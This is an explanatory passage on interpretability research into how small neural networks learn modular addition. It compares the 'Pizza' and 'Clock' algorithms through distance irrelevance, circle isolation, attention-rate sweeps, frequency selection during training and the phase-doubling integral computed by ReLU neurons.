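Another test uses the correct logit, the score the network gives to the right answer. In an ideal Clock, this score is the same for every pair of inputs, while in an ideal Pizza it depends only on a − b.

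Zhong and colleagues plotted the correct logits on a grid, with a row for each value of a − b and a column for each value of a + b. In Model A, the logits were roughly constant within each row but differed between rows. Model B showed no such pattern.

Distance irrelevance turns this visual impression into a number. For each difference d, take the p pairs whose inputs differ by d (mod p) and compute the standard deviation of their correct logits. Then average over all differences and divide by the standard deviation over all p² pairs:

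distance irrelevance = [(1/p) · Σ_d std(correct logits at difference d)] / std(all correct logits)

If the difference completely determines the correct logit, the logit does not vary within a group and the score is 0. If the difference has no influence, the logit varies about as much within a group as it does overall, and the score is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard scores from 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and scores from 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock.

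If the spread is similar at every difference, the square of a score is roughly the fraction of the variance that lies within the groups. A score of 0.17 therefore means that about 3% of the variance lies within the groups and a − b accounts for the other 97%. By the same calculation, a − b accounts for about 28% of the variance in Model B, compared with the 2% or so that random variation would give.

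This is better evidence about Model A than its symmetric gradients are, because uniform attention does not guarantee the result. The network built from squares above also has uniform attention, but its correct logits would not depend on a − b. So training, not just the architecture, produced the pattern in Model A.

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock, because its correct logits are all equal and the formula gives 0/0. The score of a network that resembles a Clock therefore depends entirely on how it deviates from the ideal. Suppose that a network's correct logits all lie between 99 and 101, and that this slight variation depends almost entirely on a − b. The network would score close to 0, like a Pizza, even though its logits are almost as constant as a Clock's, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the variation.

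High scores are also hard to interpret. When p is odd, two different pairs with the same difference have different sums, so any spread within a group is variation with a + b. The Clock predicts neither this variation nor variation with a − b. Model B's score of 0.85 is therefore evidence against the Pizza, but it doesn't directly support the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues separately trained networks without attention that received the two embedding vectors side by side instead of added together. Most of these also had very high distance irrelevance. Their correct logits formed a pattern similar but not identical to the Clock's, which the researchers left for later study.

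### Circle isolation

The correct logits of a whole network combine the effects of several circles. To separate these effects, Zhong and colleagues kept only two of the embedding table's principal components, which contain one circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then recorded what the network computed. They call this method circle isolation.

The Pizza formula predicts that each of Model A's three main circles will fail for pairs that are nearly opposite on it. These pairs differ by 26 or 33 for k = 17, by 10 or 49 for k = 3, and by 2 or 57 for k = 44. After isolation, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's did not vary with a − b.

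Isolating circles also showed how much the networks depend on combining them. With one circle, Model A answered only 32.8% of the pairs correctly. For its three main circles together, Zhong and colleagues report 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another, without explaining the discrepancy. Model B reached 100% with its first six principal components, which are enough for three circles.

They then compared each isolated circle's logits with the two formulas. They included the logits for every candidate answer to every input pair, 59³ = 205,379 in total, not just those for the correct answers.

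| Model A's circle | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| k = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| k = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The relevant evidence is Model A's fit to the Pizza formula, which leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained. Its 75% on the Clock formula does not mean that it is three-quarters Clock, because the two formulas share a factor and even an ideal Pizza would score about 80% on the Clock formula.

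This is the most detailed evidence for the Pizza, because it tests the shape of the logits and involves a direct change to the network. But part of the result was again almost inevitable, because isolating a circle in a network with uniform attention nearly guarantees the conditions of Zhong and colleagues' lemma. Under those conditions, the logits must contain the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. The fit also shows that the rest of each logit is close to cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the neurons double the midpoint's angle accurately.

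Isolating a circle can also change the behavior being studied. Model A's embedding contains three weaker circles, each strong for the pairs on which one of the main circles is weak, and isolating a main circle removes any correction they provide. The 99% fit therefore describes what each main circle does alone. The whole network may behave differently, as the 98% fit of the Clock formula in Yip and colleagues' network suggests.

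Zhong and colleagues report no corresponding fits for Model B. They do report that, after isolation, its correct logits varied with a + b, whereas an ideal Clock's would be constant. They conjecture that Model B adds the angles almost perfectly, so that all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, but that once the other circles are removed, the final step scores some answers higher than others, whichever pair produced them.

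This conjecture is plausible and fits the finding that pairs with the same sum received the same correct logit, but the paper did not test it. One test would be to look at the point that an isolated circle produces just before the scoring step. If the conjecture is right, pairs with the same sum should give the same point, and the variation should come from the output weights.

### When the metrics disagree

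When gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance indicate different algorithms for the same network, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza. They use gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock, reasoning that multiplying the inputs makes the gradients asymmetric. Among the many networks they trained, those with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1.

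Under this rule, a network that scores high on both metrics is neither a Pizza nor a Clock. The rule also cannot confirm that a network is a Clock, because low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance can both have other causes. The agreement between the metrics is weaker confirmation than it appears, because a network with uniform attention has nearly symmetric gradients whether or not it is a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later recomputed both metrics over every triple and found that neither always separates networks with uniform attention from those with ordinary attention.

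## What decides which algorithm a network learns?

After comparing Models A and B, Zhong and colleagues trained many more networks, varying their attention, width, depth and method of combining the two inputs. They sorted these networks by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. How a network combines its inputs had the largest effect on these scores, but width, depth and chance also mattered. For some influences, such as the starting weights, the best evidence is about which circles a network forms rather than what it does with them.

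### Turning attention up and down

To fill in the range between uniform and ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues blended the two using the attention rate α:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the table of weights that an attention head normally gives its inputs, and J is a table of the same size filled with ones. At α = 0 the head adds its inputs, and at α = 1 it works as usual.

A little algebra shows how the blend affects multiplication. As before, let v(t) be the vector that a head takes from the number t, and let A be the weight that ordinary attention gives to a. The blended head's output is

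(1 − α/2)·(v(a) + v(b)) + α·(A − 0.5)·(v(a) − v(b)).

A Pizza needs only the plain sum, v(a) + v(b). The other term can contain the products that a Clock needs, because A can vary with the inputs. For a given A, the ratio of this term to the sum is α/(2 − α) times its value with ordinary attention, which is a third at α = 0.5 and a nineteenth at α = 0.1. A network can partly compensate by making A vary more, or by using one head to cancel another head's sum. Lowering α therefore makes it gradually harder for attention to multiply, but multiplication becomes impossible only at α = 0.

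Zhong and colleagues used the same modulus (59), share of pairs for training (80%) and number of passes (20,000) as for Models A and B. They trained with AdamW, a common training method, using a weight decay of 2, and picked α at random between 0 and 1 for each run. One set of one-layer transformers had width 128, meaning each embedding vector had 128 entries. Another set had random widths from 32 to 512, and a third had width 128 and two to four layers. They discarded the minority of runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the pairs not used for training.

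The one-layer networks of width 128 had Pizza-like scores at low values of α and Clock-like scores at high values, with a clear changeover in between. In wider networks, the changeover came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear in α and width, but they drew it with logistic regression, which in its basic form always produces a straight boundary. The straight line they drew is therefore not evidence that the boundary is linear.

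The boundary also depends on the cut-offs used to separate Pizzas from everything else. Zhong and colleagues used 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. The second cut-off is looser than the range of 0 to 0.4 they consider typical of the Pizza, so some networks on the Pizza side of the boundary would count as Clocks by the paper's own ranges.

### Does attention cause the change?

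Because α was random, no other property of a run could have determined it, so the sweep is good evidence that changing α changes the scores.

The evidence that changing the attention rate α switches the algorithm is weaker, because the main plots include only networks with circular embeddings. The attention rate seems to affect which networks have them, since Zhong and colleagues saw non-circular embeddings appear at low rates. Selecting runs by an outcome that α influences can distort the comparison. They also published the plots without this filter, and those are noisier.

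Uniform attention by itself makes the gradients nearly symmetric, so gradient symmetricity is bound to rise somewhat as α approaches 0. Distance irrelevance is therefore more informative here.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues retrained both kinds of transformer many times, and their results suggest that attention affects distance irrelevance much less than gradient symmetricity. For each metric, they compared the scores under uniform and ordinary attention using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It was 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, which uniform attention almost determines, but only 0.21 for distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues treat as the decisive sign of a Pizza. This is not an exact replication, because the learning rates and weight decay differed from those of Zhong and colleagues, and also between the two kinds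 of transformer.

### Why width might matter

Zhong and colleagues explain both trends by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, their term for the rest of the network, including the ReLU layer. The network learns a Clock when α is high and attention has more influence, and a Pizza when α is low and the linear layers have more influence. Extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because their outputs become longer vectors while each attention head still weights an input with a single number.

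The sizes of the networks fit this account. Each transformer had four attention heads regardless of its width, but the number of neurons was four times the width. Increasing the width from 32 to 512 therefore raised the number of neurons from 128 to 2,048 without changing the number of attention weights.

But changing the width changed several things at once, including the length of the embedding vectors and the size of each head. The sweep shows that width affects the outcome, but not which of these changes is responsible. Varying the number of heads at a fixed width would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, more heads should move the changeover to a lower α.

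The explanation did lead to one successful prediction. If the changeover keeps moving to higher α as networks get wider, a wide enough network should learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention (α = 1). Zhong and colleagues tested this with transformers of width 1,024, twice the largest width in their sweep. After several tries, they got one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. By their definition it is a Pizza, and a slightly clearer one than Model A, whose distance irrelevance was 0.17.

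A network with ordinary attention can in principle learn a Pizza, since it only has to give a and b the same weight on every input. The wide network did learn one, so ordinary attention doesn't guarantee a Clock. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many tries "several" was, so we can't tell how often this happens.

### Adding the inputs or placing them side by side

Zhong and colleagues also removed attention altogether and varied how the network combined the two embedding vectors. These networks had embeddings of length 256 and 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and used the same data and training as the transformers.

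| Network | How it combines the embeddings of a and b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adder | Adds them, then applies one ReLU layer | Pizza-like to some extent |
| Deeper adder | Adds them, then applies two ReLU layers | More Pizza-like, with lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity |
| Adder with separate tables | Uses one embedding table for a and another for b, then adds | About the same as the simple adder |
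| Concatenating network | Places them side by side, then applies one ReLU layer | Very high distance irrelevance, and more often non-circular |

They also tried a version of the deeper adder that applied the first layer's weights to each embedding before adding the results. Unsurprisingly, it behaved almost identically, since the two versions differ only in that one adds a constant twice.

The contrast between adding and concatenating is large and does not involve attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found it in their own networks, where the two designs lay near opposite extremes on both metrics. The discrepancy between the designs was 1.38 for gradient symmetricity and 1.25 for distance irrelevance, far more than between the two kinds of transformer. Transformers with ordinary attention covered a wide range between these extremes.

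One might think that a concatenating network learns something different because it can compute something that an adder can't. That is true of an adder with a single embedding table, which treats a and b identically. But it is not true of the adder with separate tables. Suppose that the neurons of a concatenating network receive

P·E_a + Q·E_b + constant,

where E_a and E_b are the two embeddings, and P and Q are the weights that the network applies to them. An adder with separate tables can store P·E_a in one table and Q·E_b in the other, and its neurons will then receive exactly the same input. The reverse also works, because 59 embedding vectors of length 256 have enough room for P and Q to turn them into any two sets of vectors. The two designs can therefore compute the same functions.

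After training, however, the adder with separate tables resembled the simple adder, not the concatenating network. So the difference must come from the training process, which favors some solutions over others even when the network could represent both. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases, and Zhong and colleagues regarded this result as a warning about how much they matter. The way a network stores its weights affects how each training step changes the solution. It also affects how large the weights must be for each solution, and so how strongly weight decay discourages that solution.

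The deeper adder's extra ReLU layer probably made the Pizza easier to learn, rather than making it possible by adding another nonlinear step. When Zhong and colleagues analyzed one of these networks, they found that the second ReLU hardly did anything, because most of the values that reached it were already positive. Removing this ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly reduced the loss, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. The extra layer in that network was effectively just another set of weighted sums, and two sets of weighted sums in a row can do nothing that one can't.

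Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret the contrast more skeptically. They argue that the two metrics detect only whether neurons shift their inputs by different angles. A neuron working on one circle receives roughly cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. In a simple adder, φ and φ′ must be equal, whereas a concatenating network can learn them separately for each neuron. The points it computes then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, rather than on a disc. If they are right, the way of combining the inputs does change what happens inside the network, but the change isn't a switch between the Pizza and the Clock, since concatenating networks have no attention with which to multiply.

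### Changes that made little difference

Zhong and colleagues repeated the one-layer sweep with three changes to the transformer, and each time again found Pizzas, Clocks and a transition between them.

One variant replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function that many language models use, and this had little effect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that may explain why. They trained a network with ReLU for p = 23 and then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and eˣ, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x and x³. These networks need a nonlinearity with an even part, a component that has the same value at x and −x. Both ReLU and GeLU have one. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, so its even part is |x|/2.

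In another variant, the transformer had separate embeddings for the first and second number. Training often aligned the two circles of embeddings, but not always with equal numbers at the same point. In one Pizza, the point for 6 as the first number lay close to the point for 3 as the second, so the correct logit on that circle was near its maximum for 6 + 3 rather than for two equal numbers. The Pizza can therefore work without a shared embedding table, as long as training aligns the two circles up to a rotation.

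The remaining variant added an equals sign after the two numbers, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The network then produces its answer at the equals sign rather than at the position of b. Zhong and colleagues found the same changeover with this format, so the difference in format is unlikely to explain why they found Pizzas and Nanda and colleagues did not.

### Networks without clean circles

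The account so far leaves out most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, because they excluded those with non-circular embeddings.

| Layers | Share of successful runs with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Depth therefore had a large effect on the embeddings, at least by this measure. About nine in ten of the deeper networks learned the task perfectly, but their embeddings didn't meet the standard for circles. Many of the non-circular networks still had low distance irrelevance and symmetric gradients, the usual signs of the Pizza algorithm.

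Zhong and colleagues illustrated two non-circular embeddings and left the detailed analysis to others. In one network, the first principal component formed a nearly straight line after they reordered the numbers along the horizontal axis. In another, the first three components traced a looping three-dimensional curve that resembled a Lissajous curve. A point traces a Lissajous curve when it swings back and forth at different frequencies in different directions.

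That definition suggests a simple explanation for the loops. If a network has two circles of frequencies 3 and 17, a researcher who plots a wave from one against a wave from the other will get a Lissajous curve, even though both circles are intact. McCracken and colleagues later gave this explanation, having found that Lissajous curves appear when the two plotted components belong to neurons of different frequencies, and circles appear when the neurons have the same frequency.

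Principal components can also blend the circles. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared an embedding's principal components with its Fourier waves and concluded that the components only loosely approximate the circles. Even slight blending is enough to make a network fail the circularity test, which averages over four components. If three of them are perfect waves, the network fails if more than 2% of the fourth's variance is in other waves.

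Some of the "non-circular" networks are therefore probably ordinary networks whose circles the method failed to separate, though it is unclear how many. The straight line is harder to explain this way. If the rearranged numbers go up in equal steps, the line is a sawtooth wave, which rises steadily and then drops back. Only about 61% of a sawtooth's variance is in its main frequency, and the rest is in multiples of that frequency, so blending two or three circles would not produce one.

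### Grids instead of circles

Some networks seem to learn without circles. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) studied a much simpler network with uniform attention, p = 17 and 32 neurons. Its embeddings had two dimensions, so they could be plotted directly, without principal components. The 17 points tended to form either a circle or a grid.

A network that places numbers on a grid can add them by adding their positions, a method that differs from both the Clock and the Pizza. Suppose that each step to the right adds 1 and each step up adds 4. The number 6 is then two steps to the right and one up, at (2, 1), and 11 is at (3, 2). Adding the positions gives (5, 3), which stands for 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, or 0 (mod 17). The pair 7 and 10 lands on the same spot. Other pairs with the same answer can land elsewhere (16 and 1 give (1, 4), for example), so the later layers have to learn which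 answer belongs to each spot. This method doesn't use angles. In the circular networks, by contrast, pairs with the same answer lay along lines through the center, and Muşat identified these networks with the Pizza.

Muşat trained 100 networks at each of four levels of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the number of networks that formed circles rose from 0 to 1, then 12, then 18. The others also became more regular. Out of 153 pairs, Muşat counted those whose nearest neighbor had a different answer as imperfections, and the average number per network fell from 102 to 32.

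Because Muşat set the weight decay, this is evidence that weight decay causes circles to form more often, at least in these small networks. The proposed explanation is that weight decay keeps the neurons' constants small, which makes each neuron's ReLU bend close to the center of the plot. The neuron can then distinguish points by direction more easily than by distance from the center, so training tends to align the pairs that share an answer along a common direction. A circle does this well.

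To test this idea, Muşat replaced the network with a simulation of 17 particles, one for each number. Pairs of particles with the same modular sum attracted each other and other pairs repelled each other, which tends to produce grids. An additional force aligned pairs with the same sum. Circles appeared in none of 100 simulations with this alignment force at half strength, 17 at normal strength and 56 at double strength. The simulation shows that a stronger tendency to align is enough to turn grids into circles, but it doesn't prove that training works by the same forces.

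These networks were less accurate than those of Zhong and colleagues. At the three levels of weight decay that produced any circles, the circular networks averaged between 60% and 77% accuracy on unseen pairs, and the others averaged between 35% and 52%. Two dimensions can hold only one circle, so the network can't use several frequencies to correct errors. It is therefore unclear how common grids are among larger networks that learn the task perfectly.

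In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned another small network, a language model with 11,856 parameters and embeddings of length 16, on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The networks that generalized had periodic outputs, but their digit embeddings did not form a clean circle. Ootani did not try to determine which algorithm these networks used.

### Pizza-like patterns early in training

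The algorithm may also change during training. Zhong and colleagues examined a transformer with ordinary attention at several points in its training, keeping one pair of principal components at a time. Its logits for the correct answers showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, but the pattern gradually disappeared.

The starting weights probably explain much of this. Attention depends on scores that the network computes from its inputs, and when the starting weights are small and random, these scores are all close to zero. Each head then attends almost equally to a and b, so a transformer with ordinary attention starts training much like one with uniform attention. It can multiply in its attention only after the heads have learned to respond to the inputs.

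If so, a network might end up as a Pizza because it learns the task before its heads have changed much. That would fit the wide Pizza with ordinary attention, since a network with more neurons might learn the task sooner. But this is speculation, and the observation comes from a single training run. In that run a Pizza-like stage came before the final mechanism, but the final mechanism may not have grown out of it. One test would be to start the heads with attention weights that already vary with the inputs and see whether the Pizza-like stage disappears.

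Patterns that appear early in training also need cautious interpretation because the circles are still forming. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the output weights usually become visibly organized before the embedding circle settles. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the components they isolated during training may not have been circles, in which case the Pizza formula would not strictly apply to them.

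In networks with uniform attention, the relative importance of the circles also changes during training. After 600 passes, removing one of the weaker circles from such a network reduced its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the fully trained Model A, removing all three weaker circles reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Networks may therefore rely on the weaker circles to supplement the main ones early in training, but much less later.

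### Which frequencies win

The starting weights influence which circles a network forms. A random embedding contains a little of every frequency, but only a few remain after training. Ding and colleagues repeatedly trained networks from the same starting embedding while varying the other starting weights and the training pairs. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate.

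That correlation could have had some other cause, so they changed the initial strengths directly. They enlarged or shrank one frequency's wave in the starting embedding, then trained the network as usual. The frequency survived nearly every time when it started much stronger than the rest, but rarely when it started much weaker. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they altered only that frequency's strength.

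He and colleagues studied the same question in individual neurons. Their networks added the two inputs and had no attention. Each neuron's weights started as a mixture of all 11 frequencies available for p = 23, and by the end of training nearly every neuron had just one.

Their analysis depends on how well a neuron's input and output weights match. Suppose that, for frequency k, the neuron's input weights contain the wave r·cos(w_k t + φ) and its output weights contain the wave s·cos(w_k c + ψ). The input is largest when a and b both lie at the angle −φ, so that their sum lies at −2φ. The output weights favor the answer at −ψ. The neuron therefore votes for the right answer if ψ = 2φ, and the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far it is from doing so. While the weights are small, the three quantities change at approximately these rates:

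rate of change of r ≈ 2p·r·s·cos D

rate of change of s ≈ p·r²·cos D

rate of change of D ≈ −p·(4s − r²/s)·sin D

If r and s start out equal, the last equation pulls D toward zero. Under the other two equations, the waves grow faster the better aligned they are and the larger they already are. For example, a frequency that is misaligned by 10° initially grows about twice as fast as one of the same size that is misaligned by 60°. The first frequency grows even faster as its size increases, so it soon becomes much larger than the other.

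At this stage the frequencies develop independently, because the equations for one don't contain any of the others, although He and colleagues describe the process as competition. They proved that if all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. The proof assumes that the neurons square their inputs, that the weights start small and that the network trains on every pair. In their experiments, ReLU networks behaved nearly the same way, except that small components also appeared at multiples of the dominant frequency. When they held back a quarter of the pairs, adding weight decay removed most of what remained of the other frequencies.

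None of this directly explains why one network becomes a Clock and another a Pizza. The networks of He and colleagues always add their inputs, and those of Ding and colleagues always concatenate them, so neither could switch between multiplying in attention and averaging. A network's starting weights could determine its frequencies without affecting how it uses them.

Some evidence suggests that chance also affects which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to get their wide Pizza, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that scores varied widely among transformers with ordinary attention and the same training settings. Even rounding errors can change the result of training. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same starting weights but a different number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding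 errors. Of those runs, 49 switched between generalizing and failing to generalize, but the experiment did not measure which algorithm the networks learned. Researchers could test that more directly with the method Ding and colleagues used on frequencies, by altering one feature of the starting weights of a transformer close to the boundary between Pizza and Clock and checking whether it learns the other algorithm instead.

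## Do trained networks run one algorithm or a mixture?

A network can double an angle as the Pizza requires and still produce logits that look more like a Clock's. Yip and colleagues found this when they worked out what the ReLU layer does in transformers with uniform attention. The layer mostly implements a Pizza, but each neuron's input usually contains a small extra wave, which supports the right answer on the nearly opposite pairs that a Pizza handles badly.

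### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues had already examined the weights of one of their deeper adders. They listed 44 neurons that served a single circle and showed that a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs came close to the cosine of the doubled angle. This result confirmed that the doubling happens but didn't explain why those weights produce it.

Yip and colleagues looked for the rule behind such weights. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59, 512 neurons and a fixed attention weight of ½ on each number. (Their attention rate runs opposite to Zhong and colleagues', so uniform attention is 1 in their paper.) Their main network used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and nearly every neuron specialized in one of them. In most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% of that in the output weights.

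Suppose that a neuron on the circle of frequency k responds to the number t with the wave cos(w_k t + φ), where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. Averaging the waves for a and b gives the neuron's input:

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φ), where s = w_k(a + b)/2.

The neuron's output weights form another wave, cos(w_k c + ψ). Yip and colleagues found that the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. For k = 12, a straight line fitted to the phases had an R² above 0.99. The first few neurons on Zhong and colleagues' list roughly follow the same rule.

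One neuron alone is a poor guide to the answer, because it is active for about half of all input pairs and its output weights support many candidates at once. The doubling comes from adding up the whole group. In the k = 12 group the phases cover the full circle, with an average gap of 0.054 radians (about 3°), so the sum over neurons behaves much like an integral over φ. Leaving out the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2) for the moment, the integral over a full turn is

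∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

To see where the 2/3 comes from, let θ = s + φ and δ = w_k(a + b − c). Because 2s = w_k(a + b), the second cosine becomes cos(2θ − δ), which equals cos 2θ·cos δ + sin 2θ·sin δ. The sine part integrates to zero because ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign. That leaves cos δ times the integral of cos θ·cos 2θ from −90° to 90°, since ReLU[cos θ] is zero outside that range. The product cos θ·cos 2θ equals (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2. Over that range, cos θ integrates to 2 and cos 3θ to −2/3, so the integral of the product is half their sum, or 2/3.

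The omitted factor, cos(w_k(a − b)/2), scales every neuron's input. If it is negative, its minus sign has the same effect as shifting every φ by half a turn. This shifts 2φ by a full turn, which leaves the output wave unchanged. Restoring the factor therefore multiplies the output by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which gives the Pizza's logit.

Yip and colleagues describe this as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

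The eight-neuron circuit described earlier computes a crude version of the same sum, with phases 45° apart, and its angle is wrong by up to 3.2°. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons would reduce the largest error to about 0.35°. The average gap of 0.054 radians implies about 116 neurons for k = 12, although their spacing is irregular.

### How well the account holds up

To test the account, Yip and colleagues compared the network's actual sums with the integral. They split ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The linear part contributes nothing to the integral, because cos θ·cos 2θ averages to zero over a full turn, so all the doubling comes from the absolute-value part. For that part, the network's sums differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

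They measured that error by brute force, which is easy with 3,481 input pairs but shows only that the layer gives the expected results. As a stricter test of understanding, they also proved a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. They added these errors and allowed for output phases that are not exactly double, which gave a limit that holds for every a, b and c.

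| Frequency | Measured error, relative to the integral | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 or more would be worthless, since a layer that always output zero would satisfy it. These limits are low enough to show that the account captures something real about the weights, but they are more than ten times the measured errors and far too loose to prove that the network answers correctly. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that partly cancel out where rectangles overlap on one stretch of the curve and leave a gap on the next. They had no efficient way to take this cancellation into account.

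They then repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. In 100 networks, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten of the 512 neurons. The remaining 24 networks fit the account less well.

Yip and colleagues did the more detailed checks only on the 100 networks that passed. In 78 of these, the doubled-phase rule had an R² above 0.9 for every main frequency. The 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the measured error was below 0.1 for 295 of them (82%). For those 295, the median proved limit on the error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 if the layer is assumed to output nothing.

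The evidence that phases are evenly spaced is weaker. Yip and colleagues counted phases as roughly uniform if the average gap between neighboring phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 of the 100 networks met this standard. Phases placed at random on a circle would meet it about half the time. The networks seem to have enough neurons for the sum to work without even spacing.

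### Majority voting

The networks of He and colleagues, which have no attention, also ended up with doubled phases. Their main network, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, used all 11 available frequencies. Within each frequency group, the phases covered the circle almost uniformly and the neurons had weights of similar size.

They describe the way these neurons combine as majority voting. The algebra is simplest if the neurons square their inputs. One neuron's contribution to candidate c is then proportional to

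cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · [cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + 2cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets, which favors the right answer, is the only one that does not depend on φ, so it adds up across neurons. The other two vary from neuron to neuron and cancel when the phases are evenly spread. The same cancellation occurs in Yip and colleagues' integral.

To test how much the spread of phases matters, He and colleagues built idealized networks of 128 neurons. With phases across the full circle and all 11 frequencies, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. When they confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving all 23 answers equal probability. With phases across the full circle but only one frequency, the loss was 1.64.

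Even a perfectly balanced vote leaves an error that more neurons can't remove. The factor cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) equals ½ + ½cos(w_k(a − b)), and the second term produces support for two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. For 7 + 9 with p = 23, the right answer is 16 and these two wrong answers are 14 and 18. In suitable units, He and colleagues' formula gives 16 a logit of 10.5, 14 and 18 logits of 4.75 each, and every other candidate −1. The right answer still has the highest logit, and larger weights increase its margin.

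An ideal Pizza has a milder form of the same problem. Its factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π, and its largest oscillating term is (4/(3π))·cos(w_k(a − b)). On each circle, it therefore supports 2a and 2b each a third as strongly as it supports the right answer.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to all finite Abelian groups, in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, as in modular addition. Its networks have neurons that square their inputs and separate weights for each input, and they train on the complete table. The paper proves that training from random weights leads to matched phases, an even spread of frequencies and a majority vote. Voting therefore doesn't depend on any special property of addition modulo a prime, although the proof doesn't cover ReLU.

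### Why a Pizza's logits can look like a Clock's

The complete logits of Yip and colleagues' main network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, but the contribution from the absolute-value half of ReLU fits the Pizza formula better.

| Part of the network's output | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| All the logits | 98% | 86% |
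| Contribution of the absolute-value half of ReLU | 85% | 99% |

The 86% is weak evidence for a Pizza, since even an ideal Clock would score about 81%. But the second row shows that the network contains a nearly perfect Pizza. Something in the linear half of ReLU must be making the complete logits look like a Clock's.

Yip and colleagues traced it to the second-largest wave in each neuron's input, which usually has twice the neuron's main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12, for example, also contain a wave of frequency 24. For neurons of frequency 22 the secondary frequency is 44, which is the mirror image of 15 when p = 59. The secondary wave's phase is about 2φ + π, so averaging it over a and b gives

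−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b) + 2φ).

The linear half of ReLU passes on half of this. The output weights multiply it by cos(w_k c + 2φ), and the product of the two waves in φ is

½cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ).

Over a full turn of φ, the second term integrates to zero and the first to π·cos(w_k(a + b − c)). With the minus sign and the ½ from ReLU, the contribution to the logit is

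−(π/2) · cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

multiplied by the strength of the secondary wave relative to the main one. Yip and colleagues reached the same expression by putting the secondary wave through ReLU on its own. That is a simplification, since ReLU acts on a neuron's whole input and not on each wave separately. The linear half avoids this difficulty, because it treats a sum of waves exactly as it would treat each of them alone.

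The logits therefore have two parts:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k [A_k·|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| − B_k·cos(w_k(a − b))] · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where A_k and B_k are positive. The first part is the Pizza. The second is a correction that is most helpful when a and b are opposite on the circle, where the Pizza has nothing to contribute. The table shows the expression in square brackets for A_k = 1 and B_k = 0.37.

| Angle between a and b on the circle | Pizza | Correction | Total |
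|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| 60° | 0.87 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
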